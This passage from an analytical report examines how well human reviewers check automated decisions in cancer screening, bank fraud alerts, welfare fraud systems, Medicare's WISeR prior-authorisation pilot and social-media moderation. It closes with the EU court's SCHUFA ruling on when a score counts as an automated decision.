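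MASAI shows no obvious sign of the same problem. Without AI, the radiologists found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, about the programme's usual rate before the trial. However, they were randomly assigned to read without AI in about half of their sessions, so they kept practising. In a live programme where every image comes with a score, radiologists would lose that practice unless the programme kept some sessions without AI. Those sessions would take extra reading time, but they would also let the programme measure whether its radiologists' unaided performance was getting worse.

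## Records of fraud and waste review in banking, benefits and Medicare

Fraud teams have a patchier record of what they missed than breast-screening programmes, which eventually learn of many missed cancers because the women develop symptoms. A customer whose money disappears will complain, but nobody complains when a bank overlooks money laundering or a benefits office pays a false claim.

### Bank alerts and the labels they leave behind

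Banks review transactions for payment fraud and for money laundering. Payment fraud checks have to finish before the money leaves, so analysts have only minutes. Money-laundering checks cover patterns over weeks or months. In both, activity that scores above a threshold becomes an alert, which an analyst either closes or escalates.

Most alerts are false because the base rate is so low, as the insurer example showed. Banks also have an incentive to set low thresholds, because a regulator can fine them for missing a launderer, while a false alert takes some analyst time and perhaps annoys a customer.

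Analysts' decisions then become training labels, which can make the next model worse without anyone noticing. Suppose a queue contains 100 accounts that are laundering money. Analysts catch 45 of the 50 that use a familiar pattern, but only 10 of the 50 that use a newer one. The bank therefore records 40 of the newer cases as harmless. A model trained on these labels learns to treat the newer pattern as mostly harmless and stops flagging it.

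The next queue has only the 50 familiar cases, and analysts again catch 45 of them. Their detection rate on the alerts they see has risen from 55% to 90%, although the bank is catching ten fewer launderers. The overlap between model and analyst has also risen, so agreement between them is even less informative than before.

### Sending each alert to the right analyst

Analysts differ in what they miss, so a bank can benefit from choosing which analyst reviews each alert. Researchers struggled to study this because no public fraud dataset recorded decisions by several analysts. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2023) built *FiFAR*, which adds 50 simulated analysts to a synthetic dataset of bank account applications. The analysts differ in their biases and in the details they pay attention to, and each can review only a limited number of cases.

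That limit changes the problem. Take two alerts and two analysts, each with time for one:

| Expected cost of errors | Ana | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert 1 | $10 | $15 |
| Alert 2 | $20 | $60 |

Ana is better than Ben at both alerts. If the system assigns alert 1 first, to the best available analyst, Ana takes it and Ben gets alert 2, at a total cost of $70. Giving alert 1 to Ben and alert 2 to Ana costs $35. The system therefore has to plan the whole batch together.

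A follow-up by the same group, *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), does this in two steps. Its method estimates how likely each analyst is to get each case wrong, then searches for the assignment with the lowest total cost that stays within everyone's workload limits. The method needs only one analyst's decision per past case, which is realistic because few banks pay several people to review the same alert. In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods.

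The gain is modest, and real teams might not get all of it. The researchers programmed the analysts' mistakes as functions of the case details, which makes them easier to learn than the mistakes of someone who is tired or new to the job. The method also requires a record of which past decisions were wrong, but the bank often never finds out whether it was right to block an application or close a laundering alert.

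### Benefits: three amounts of human involvement

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a system that could make fraud findings without human review. It looked for discrepancies between claimants' records and their employers'. One of its methods spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter. Someone who earned $6,000 in six weeks, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned about $460 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including the weeks they claimed benefits. MiDAS sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for a fraud finding. Penalties could reach four times the disputed amount.

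Charette (2018), in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, reports the results of the state's own review. The system had made 40,195 fraud findings with no human involvement, and 85% of them were wrong. Staff had some involvement in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were wrong.

Cases with human involvement had about half the error rate of those without, but staff still endorsed thousands of false accusations. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and "some involvement" could mean anything from a proper investigation to a click. Staff may also have seen the same misleading averages as the software. A reviewer can easily clear such a case by asking the employer which weeks the person worked, but will probably get it wrong by only reading the file.

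The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first benefit payment. The model refers suspicious requests to staff. Booth (2024) reported in the Guardian, based on documents obtained by the Public Law Project, that an internal fairness analysis had found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom the model selected. DWP replied that a human always decides whether someone gets a payment, and it judged continued use of the model reasonable and proportionate.

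Human review only partly addresses that finding, because reviewers can prevent wrongful refusals but can't undo the model's selection of people to investigate. For example, suppose two groups of 10,000 claimants each include 100 who committed fraud. The model flags 500 people in one group and 1,000 in the other, including 80 of the fraudulent claimants each time. Even if reviewers never make a mistake, 420 honest people in the first group and 920 in the second would be investigated while they wait for money.

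DWP withheld which ages and nationalities the model selected more often, on the grounds that fraudsters might exploit the details. A criminal with a list of stolen identities could use them to pick the identities least likely to be selected, even though people can't change their own age to avoid a check. That risk would justify keeping the details from the public, but not from an independent auditor.

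Poland's system for sorting job seekers is one of the few with a published override rate. According to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, advisers changed the algorithm's category in 0.58% of cases. Advisers interviewed the job seekers and entered the answers that the algorithm scored, so they had all the information the algorithm used, plus anything they noticed in the conversation. Heavy workloads and managers who discouraged changes are a more likely explanation for the low rate than categories that were nearly always right.

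### How Medicare's WISeR pilot works

Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, provides the most detailed recent record. Traditional Medicare seldom required prior authorisation (approval before treatment). In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) expanded its use in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington through a six-year pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The pilot covers 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). They include steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and, in some states, skin substitutes for wounds.

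Each state has its own private contractor. A doctor sends the contractor a request with the patient's notes, scans and treatment history, and software compares these with Medicare's existing coverage criteria. Virtix Health, the Washington contractor, explains in *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* that the software may approve a request but may not deny one. A licensed clinician must review every denial (CMS calls a denial a "non-affirmation"). These clinicians work for the contractors, not for Medicare.

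A doctor can also skip the advance request, treat the patient and submit the claim afterwards, in which case a clinician reviews every claim before Medicare pays. The software therefore decides without a clinician only when it approves a request made in advance. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* describes automatic approval "wherever possible" as the aim.

After a denial, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with one of the contractor's clinicians. Human review probably helps most in this discussion, because the clinician's first review relies on the same file the software read, and the treating doctor can now explain what that file leaves out, such as why an earlier treatment failed.

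### How the contractors earn money

Contractors in Medicare's WISeR model receive a share of the spending that their denials avert, and nothing for approvals. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS calculates the payment for a denied request by taking the average Medicare spending on that service in the region, then applying a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the contractor's quality. The contractor's share can reach 20%, according to *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026).

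CMS argues that several rules discourage wrongful denials. Contractors get at most one payment per patient for a given service, and they bear the cost of processing every resubmission. They lose the payment if a resubmission or an appeal reverses the denial. CMS also audits their decisions, pays them less if they are inaccurate or late, and can remove a contractor that performs badly.

The quality adjustment looks weak. Low scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS for records of the programme. A contractor that lost the full 10% could recover it by denying about 11% more requests of the same value. The threat of removal may matter more, but only if CMS is willing to act on it.

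The rule about reversals works only if patients and doctors contest bad decisions. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, they appealed only one in ten denials in 2024, although four in five appeals succeeded, according to figures that Terzo links to. If appeals were as rare and as successful in WISeR, they would reverse only about 8% of denials. Unlimited resubmissions should correct some of the remaining bad decisions.

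### What the figures show about denials

No complete set of approval rates exists for the six states, but partial figures have come out for four of them:

| State and contractor | Reported results | Where the figures come from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oklahoma, Humata Health | 88% approved immediately, 12% sent to a physician and nurse | The company's chief executive |
| Texas, Cohere Health | 62% approved at first, 84% after physician review | Washington Post Intelligence |
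| Ohio, Innovaccer | About 80% approved | The company's slides, August 2026 |
| Washington, Virtix Health | More denials than approvals | CMS records for January to March 2026 |

Humata's chief executive gave the Oklahoma figures to Think Global Health and said that many of the 12% also end in approval. Humata's denial rate must therefore be below 12%, while Virtix denied more than half of the requests it decided in its first three months. Some of this gap could come from the mix of services, the quality of the paperwork or the chaotic start in Washington. CMS could check for these differences, but outsiders don't have the data.

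The software left 38% of requests for people to decide in Texas but only 12% in Oklahoma. This difference is harder to explain, because the same regional Medicare contractor, Novitas, handles claims in both states and the coverage rules should be much the same. One likely reason is that the two companies require different levels of certainty before approving a request automatically. Neither has disclosed its threshold, so a doctor in Texas cannot tell whether a request went to a physician because it was weak or because the software requires a high level of certainty.

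The Texas figures relayed in PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* are also the closest available measure of how often reviewers override the software in the programme. If both percentages refer to all requests, the software didn't approve 38 of every 100, and physicians then approved 22 of those 38, or 58%. This may mostly show that the software refers many acceptable requests to physicians, since it isn't recommending a denial when it declines to approve. Some of the later approvals may also have followed new documents from the requesting doctor.

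Critics compare the 84% approval rate with that of Medicare Advantage plans, which fully or partly approved more than 92% of requests in 2024. WISeR covers only services that the government already suspected of overuse, so a lower rate isn't surprising. Abe Sutton, who runs the CMS innovation centre responsible for the pilot, said he expected some difference at the outset. Cohere's chief medical officer expects approvals to rise as doctors get used to the documentation requirements. A higher approval rate alone wouldn't show whether patients were benefiting from more complete notes or doctors had just learned what the software looks for, without any change in who gets treated.

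In slides included in the Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Program* (2026), Innovaccer reports 45,000 cases since May. The company had dismissed about 22% of them, for reasons such as a service outside the pilot, and was waiting for medical records on about 15%. Ohio's 80% approval rate can't be a share of all 45,000 cases, because the three figures add up to 117%. If it is a share of the remaining 28,000 or so, Innovaccer had approved about half of all cases. Dismissals don't count as denials, but they still leave patients without approval.

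Sources disagree on the number of denials. EFF writes that two contractors denied over 20,000 requests in the first three months, citing a status report from 30 March. Terzo, writing about the same release of roughly 1,000 pages, puts the figure for two contractors at 5,944. It isn't clear which is right, and neither figure comes with the total number of requests needed to calculate a denial rate.

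### Delays and warnings

CMS expects an answer to each request within three days. EFF reports that CMS records include one request that waited 83 days and a significant number that missed the limit in the first months. Doctors in Ohio said they had to postpone procedures for patients in severe pain.

CMS was already pressing the contractors. A second release of records in October, which Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced, included its letters to four of the six. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, summarises them:

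- On 6 February, CMS told Genzeon in New Jersey that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some of them for 23 days.
- On 20 February, it told Innovaccer that its online portal had missed even an extended deadline, and threatened to withhold payment.
- On 27 February, it told Zyter in Arizona that it had learned the company had sent no decision letters.
- On 17 March, it questioned Virtix about blank or incomplete letters and about "denial patterns that raise questions".

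Genzeon took full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a late start and said the faults were technical and hadn't affected clinical review. The release has no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer.

Innovaccer had warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software wasn't ready. According to EFF, CMS refused to delay, so the company said it would approve every request automatically until the software worked. This plan was equivalent to setting the approval threshold so leniently that no request would reach a clinician. It complied with the rule on human review because the rule applies only to denials.

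Virtix Health says its average turnaround fell from a peak of 8.97 days to 0.51 days by the eleventh week. CMS wrote to the company about blank letters and odd denial patterns that same week, counting from the launch on 5 January, so fast decisions could evidently still be bad.

The 0.51-day average also covers only part of the wait. After Virtix decides, the regional Medicare contractor takes another two to three days to issue the tracking number needed for payment. In an April survey of 16 hospitals by the Washington State Hospital Association, which Hanson cites, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals used to complete in about two weeks. Resubmissions may account for much of the difference, because the average is per decision and a patient may need three decisions. Hospitals might also have recalled their worst weeks rather than typical ones.

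### Limits of the Medicare records

The letters and status reports mostly cover the first few months of a rushed programme, and some of the worst problems were broken portals and missing letters rather than poor judgement by software or clinicians. These documents don't show how many patients went without care they needed. EFF opposes the programme's design and the companies have an interest in keeping their contracts, so neither is a neutral source.

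Very little information is available about the AI. EFF asked for tests of accuracy, bias and invented information, but its inventory of the released records lists no such tests. An engineer at one of the contractors told Think Global Health anonymously that the software performs much like the text-analysis tools insurers have used for decades. The engineer also claimed that CMS staff make the final decisions, which conflicts with CMS's account and with a finding by GAO, Congress's audit office, that the pilot effectively hands decisions to the companies.

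In June, 31 members of Congress asked CMS for each state's approvals, denials and dismissals, and for how often appeals and conversations with clinicians reverse a denial (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). They also asked when CMS will publish its first audit. The reversal rates would be especially useful. A high rate after conversations would suggest that the first review lacked evidence the treating doctor had, while a high rate when nothing had been added to the file would suggest careless reading.

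Savings will also be hard to interpret. Skin substitutes dominate the spending in question, and a separate nationwide price change should cut Medicare's spending on them by nearly 90% in 2026, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*. A simple comparison with 2025 would count savings from the new price as savings from the reviews.

### Comparing the systems

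Time per case is the figure most often missing. The timings for the retailer's fraud analysts came from an experiment, and WISeR's contractors report turnaround, which is mostly waiting. A physician could spend two minutes or an hour on a case with a half-day turnaround. Even in their long list, the lawmakers don't ask how many minutes a clinician spends on a denial, although this would be one of the simplest signs of whether the review is genuine.

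Override rates range from 0.58% in Poland to perhaps 58% in Texas, but neither rate measures how often the reviewers were right. The Polish advisers faced pressure not to change anything. The Texan physicians were deciding cases the software had left open, so they had no recommendation to overrule. The share of overrides that later evidence supported would be more informative, but it has not been published for any of these systems.

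The incentives mostly encourage suspicion. Banks fear fines for missed crimes, Michigan could collect penalties from the people it accused, and WISeR's contractors are paid only for denials. Human reviewers don't automatically counteract this because they usually work for the organisation that benefits, which puts WISeR's clinicians in a particularly awkward position. An independent clinician with the same file and skill might decide differently, and CMS could test this by sending one a random sample of denials.

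Some organisations check what their systems clear. Banks examine samples of activity just under the alert threshold, a practice called below-the-line testing. DWP bases its annual estimates of benefit fraud on a random sample of claims, so it can find fraud that no model flagged. CMS says it regularly audits WISeR contractors' determinations, but does not specify whether the audits include automatic approvals. Wrongful approvals are probably the smaller worry, though, given how the contractors earn money. The errors most likely to stay hidden in WISeR are denials that nobody contested, which an audit limited to appealed cases would miss.

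## Platform data and studies on content moderation

Medicare's contractors need a clinician's decision before they can deny a request, but on social networks, software generally removes most rule-breaking posts by itself and moderators decide the small remainder. The largest platforms publish far more figures than banks or insurers do because EU law requires a report every six months, but the figures are hard to use.

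### How a post reaches a moderator

When someone uploads a post, a classifier (a model trained on past decisions) or a large language model scores it. The platform automatically removes near-certain violations and queues doubtful posts for review, along with posts that users have reported. A moderator then applies the platform's written policy, and the user can appeal.

Facebook ranks its queue by severity and spread as well as by likelihood of violation, so a possible death threat that thousands of people are sharing can come before a near-certain insult with ten readers. A post near the bottom may get most of its views before a moderator sees it.

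Meta now also uses language models to take posts out of the review queue when it is highly confident that they don't break a rule, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Moderators then see neither the clearest violations nor the clearest false alarms. *HateBuffer* (2025) describes a simpler system at YouTube and Spotify, which sort comments into categories such as public, held for review and likely spam, and leave the ambiguous ones to people.

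### How many removals a person decides

Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. Human reviewers were involved in the other 6 million or so, an average of about 13 per working day for each of TikTok's 3,738 EU moderators. This average is a poor measure of their workload because moderators also handle appeals and review posts they decide to leave up.

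The share is harder to establish for other platforms. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law for online platforms, companies record each restriction they impose in a public database and also publish summary reports. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the database with the reports for the second half of 2025, using all 630 million entries from eight large platforms.

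In the database, TikTok labels most of its decisions as fully automated, and X labels nearly all of its decisions as manual. But X acted on posts almost instantly, which is hard to reconcile with a person reading them. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but labelled no database entries as fully automated. YouTube, Pinterest and LinkedIn also reported much more automation in their summaries than in the database.

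Even the totals differ between the platforms' reports and the database. YouTube reported about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service (excluding ads), but its database entries show only 170,000. Snapchat reported 2,961 actions that followed notices from ordinary users, while the database has about 1.76 million. For several of the largest platforms, the volume of decisions is therefore harder to compare than the European Commission, which introduced a common template for the reports in July 2025, says it is.

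### Why published error rates don't compare

The template also has entries for automated moderation's precision, recall (also called sensitivity) and accuracy (the share of all its decisions that are right).

These three numbers together reveal something the platforms don't state, which is how many of the posts in the test broke the rules. If that share is p, then:

1 − accuracy = p × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

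The first term in the brackets counts the violations that the software missed, and the second counts its false alarms. The last column below solves this for p, using the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of test posts that broke the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
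| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

Facebook seems to have tested its software on roughly its normal mix of posts, where violations are rare, so the software could miss almost half of them and still have an accuracy that rounds to 100%. TikTok's figures imply a test in which nearly every post broke the rules. Out of 1,000 such posts, the software would catch 904 of the 964 violations and wrongly flag 22 of the 36 harmless posts. Software that flagged every post would have been right more often. The shares of violations caught, 52% for Facebook and 93.8% for TikTok, therefore don't show that TikTok catches far more violations than Facebook.

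This calculation assumes that each platform measured all three rates on the same posts. Snapchat can't have done so, because its precision and recall would imply an accuracy close to 90% or higher. Perhaps it averaged the rates across countries in different ways. YouTube's recall, taken literally, means that its software misses more than 99.8% of violations in user content, which seems more likely to reflect an odd definition than a nearly useless system.

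The same company can also publish several error rates. TikTok's *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report* (2025) gives 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, when the company removed over 27 million items. For the second half, TikTok announced that 97.6% of automated decisions were correct, which is the precision in the table, not the accuracy. Removals rose to 112 million, but that total included comments for the first time (Mobile Marketing Reads, *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*). These figures therefore don't show whether the software got better or worse.

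A small error rate can still mean a lot of errors. If 2.4% of TikTok's automated decisions in that half-year were wrong, it wrongly restricted about 2.5 million items in the EU. Meta reports in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted, but that about one in ten of its removals was a mistake, which is the more relevant figure for someone whose post was removed.

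### What appeals add

Reversals on appeal look like a more independent measure of error. Appeals Centre Europe (*Transparency Report*, 2026) is one of the outside bodies where people in the EU can dispute a platform's decision. Euronews (2026) reports that the centre received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. The centre reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech and overturned 70% of them. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that, in a set of more than 1,800 cases across several such bodies, 52% of resolved disputes went against the platform.

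Neither percentage is the platforms' overall error rate, because people dispute the decisions they think are wrong, and very few file a dispute at all. Even compared with only half a year of database entries, 24,000 disputes is about one for every 26,000 restrictions. But the hate-speech cases show a kind of error that precision doesn't measure. Precision covers only posts that a platform acted on, so a platform could improve its precision while leaving up more hate speech.

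### Meta raises its threshold

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would raise the confidence threshold for removing a post, but it did not disclose the old or new value. The company had estimated that 10% to 20% of the millions of removals it made each day in December 2024 were mistakes.

Meta also switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, added layers of review in some cases, and began to rely more on user reports for less severe violations. Because of these changes, its data can't show the effect of the higher thresholds alone.

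By the end of March 2025, Meta reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the US. A platform can do this by removing fewer posts, even if its judgement doesn't improve. For example, a platform that makes 15 mistakes in 100 removals can halve its mistakes by making 50 removals with the same precision. Meta did remove much less. It acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 7.4 million a year earlier, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*.

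Precision is therefore the better test. The December 2024 estimate implies a precision of 80% to 90%. By the third quarter of 2025, precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives figures of around 91% and 92%, respectively, for mid-2026. Precision probably improved, but by less than "half the mistakes" suggests. The December 2024 figure was also a rough estimate that excluded action against large spam attacks.

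The expected cost of a higher threshold is that more violations stay up. Meta measures this as prevalence, the estimated share of content views that go to rule-breaking posts. At first it barely moved. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose much more over the following 18 months:

| Quarter | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
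| --- | --- | --- |
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers, which changed how they label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Prevalence roughly tripled, but Meta attributes only part of the first increase to its effort to reduce mistakes. If the Q3 2025 explanation is right, much of the rise came from reviewers counting more posts as violations. Outsiders can't check this without the sampled posts or a version of the series labelled under the same rules throughout.

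The announcement may also have changed what people posted, because anyone who read it knew borderline posts were now more likely to stay up. Meta attributed the rise in bullying to a spike in sharing in March. Some of the people who posted the bullying content may have noticed the looser enforcement, but it's impossible to tell from the totals.

Moderators' queues probably changed as well. If posts that the software would previously have removed now go to a moderator, and a language model filters out obviously harmless posts, a larger share of the queue will break the rules. A moderator who still expects the old share would be too lenient.

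### From reviewers to language models

In May 2025, Meta wrote that language models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas. By December it planned to use less human review wherever these models could do the work. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) sets out Meta's plan to switch to "AI-first enforcement" one policy area at a time, once a model has consistently beaten the existing system in tests. Meta also announced that it would rely less on outside contractors, who had supplied many of its moderators.

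Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, cites Axios in reporting that AI was already doing half of Meta's content review by June 2026. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, describes a plan to give AI more than 90% of the review workload for specific formats by the end of the year. This doesn't mean dismissing 90% of the staff, as Hutchinson's headline could suggest.

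Moderator numbers have fallen, though. Meta reported about 5,900 moderators for the EU in its latest disclosure, down from about 7,700 in March, according to Social Media Today. TikTok's EU total fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, although it added 64 in the last six months of that period. AI is only one reason for the decline. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that layoffs in Ireland and Spain affected hundreds of workers, and that the platforms were also moving some of the work elsewhere. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that moderators whom TikTok dismissed in the UK are contesting the cuts.

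Meta's evidence for the new models consists mostly of its best examples. In early tests, AI found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. The average improvement is much smaller. According to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), Meta told the Guardian in November 2026 that its latest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations.

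Meta employees gave the Guardian a much more negative account. They described "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff, and AI that misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English. They also said that users now find it harder to get a wrong decision fixed. The employees spoke anonymously and have seen colleagues lose their jobs, and Meta disputes their account. But both accounts could be true, because a system can improve on average while doing worse on the difficult cases that employees hear about.

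Software can also make many mistakes at once. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for what *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls a very brief period. Thousands of moderators working separately are unlikely to start making the same mistake on the same day unless their instructions change.

### Experiments on dividing the work

*Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) describes one way to use people's judgement without asking them to read every post. People decide in advance which kinds of case a model may handle alone. For example, a moderator might let the model remove comments that contain a particular slur but not comments that discuss the word. The moderator's judgement then applies to thousands of posts, which suits work where the decision on any single post matters little.

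Meta's current arrangement is broadly similar. Its experts write the policies, choose where to deploy each model, and leave decisions such as appeals against disabled accounts to people. Any rule set in advance covers only the cases its writer thought of. If a harmless word becomes an insult, someone has to notice before the rule can change.

Community Notes, which Meta began testing in the US in early 2025, are short corrections that users write and attach to misleading posts. In *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025), participants wrote notes of this kind and revised them after receiving supportive, neutral or argumentative feedback from an AI. The researchers also varied whether the feedback was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. In a second experiment, 1,354 people rated the original and revised notes. The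 feedback improved the notes, but how much depended on its type and on whether the writers engaged with it.

The writer kept the final say, and the AI supplied objections instead of a verdict to accept or reject. That could avoid some of the copying seen in other experiments. But writing a good note is a different task from deciding whether a post breaks a rule, and a moderator with a long queue has less time to work through a chatbot's objections.

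A platform could test its own moderators more directly by copying the designs of two experiments from 2026. In *ComplLLM* (2026), each participant judged whether the last reply in each of 28 conversations with a chatbot was toxic. The study compared judgements made with no help, with the AI's verdict, with a list of features the AI had noticed, and with signals chosen to complement what people already see. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) studied people reporting illegal posts. Each of its 300 participants with AI help had one case where the AI was right and one where the researchers had planted an error. Comparing kinds of help and planting errors in the same test would show whether a hint adds information and what happens when it's wrong.

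### The same rules applied to the same post

In content moderation, the overlap between reviewer and algorithm should be high because both look at the same post and apply the same written policy. Older classifiers learned from moderators' past decisions, and Meta has trained newer language models on the policy text as well as on such decisions.

Another difficulty, which card-fraud teams and hospitals face to a lesser extent, is that no later event shows whether a post was hateful under Meta's rules. To estimate precision, Meta has people label a sample of the posts it acted on, sometimes with two people per post and a third to break ties (*Precision*, 2025), so a "correct" removal is one that these people agree with.

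Human labels are therefore used to train the model, to set the standard it must beat before deployment, and to calculate its published precision. If reviewers generally misread a policy in the same way, the model will be trained to reproduce their errors, and both the pre-deployment test and the audit will count those errors as correct. "Fewer mistakes than humans" presumably means that the model agrees with a trusted group of labellers more often than ordinary moderators do.

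Meta's data show that measured prevalence depends heavily on the people who label the content. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the rise to changes in reviewer training and procedures, not to more nudity.

Replacing the labellers with AI would not solve this. In March 2026, Meta announced that its next reports would use AI tools to help measure prevalence. In the following report, Meta credited language models with reducing nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Better enforcement may well explain the fall, but if the AI that measures prevalence misses the same violations as the AI that removes posts, those violations will not be counted. Meta could check for this by having people label the same sample without seeing the AI's answers.

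A human check may also be least independent of the model on the posts where it is most needed. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), people and AI responded similarly to difficulty when reasoning about moderation dilemmas. If that pattern holds, many of the posts that a model sends to a moderator because its confidence is low will be hard for the moderator too. The moderator can still help. In the fact-checking experiment, people did better than the AI on the statements where its confidence was low, but they could search the web and the AI couldn't.

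### What a moderator may know that the model doesn't

The moderator and the algorithm read the same post, so any extra evidence the moderator has must come from outside it. The moderator may know that a phrase is a local insult, that a photograph shows last night's riot and not an old one, or that a joke refers to a politician's trial. In the overlap model, these are cues that the algorithm lacks.

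Moderators who speak the language and follow the local news have many such cues, while those who work from a machine translation and have half a minute per post have very few. A language model could probably replace the second group without much loss. Cutting local specialists would therefore harm moderation more than cutting the same number of other moderators. The Association for Progressive Communications, a digital rights network, makes this argument about South Asia in *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* and warns that online abuse has previously turned into persecution offline. The association is an advocacy group, and it doesn't measure the effects of the latest cuts.

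Meta replies that its new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages before, and understand regional code words and slang. In some places this could reverse the usual argument for human moderators, because a model that handles a language moderately well is better than having no moderator who speaks it. But covering a language doesn't mean moderating it accurately, and because Meta's 13% is an average, results could be much worse in smaller languages.

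Figures by language would help to settle this, and platforms are already meant to report them for all 24 official EU languages under the EU template. For the second half of 2025, only Facebook and Instagram supplied the full set, according to Trujillo and colleagues. LinkedIn covered 22 languages and X seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave none. Even a full set describes only the software. A platform would have to publish error rates for both its moderators and its model on the same posts, broken down by language, to show where moderators still add something.

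## Legal rulings on when a human has decided and what must be disclosed

Platforms, insurers and credit agencies often describe their software as a tool that helps a person decide. The rights of the person being judged can depend on whether that description is accurate, so courts and regulators have had to work out when human involvement amounts to a decision.

### When a score is already the decision

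Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered the limits of Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved.

A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it disclosed her score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal the factors or their weights, saying they were trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

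The court disagreed with that last point. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, and the calculation was fully automated. The effect was also significant, because banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. A score therefore counts as an automated decision itself if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The court was worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

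An automated decision of this kind is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. The GDPR's preamble says a law may authorise such decisions to monitor for fraud and tax evasion, so the ruling doesn't prohibit all fraud scores.

The court did not say how often a lender must follow the score to count as drawing on it "strongly". It relied on the German court's finding about how often lenders refuse applicants with low scores, which is essentially an override rate. Suppose two banks each refuse 97% of these applicants. Staff at one bank confirm the refusals without checking them, while staff at the other investigate every case and find that 3% deserve a loan. Both banks have the same override rate, although only the second bank's staff assess the applications.

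The ruling also concerned a score that one company sold to another. Much of the court's reasoning about the gap doesn't apply to an insurer that scores its own claims, because the insurer can explain its own model. The question is then whether its staff are involved enough that the decision is no longer "solely" automated.

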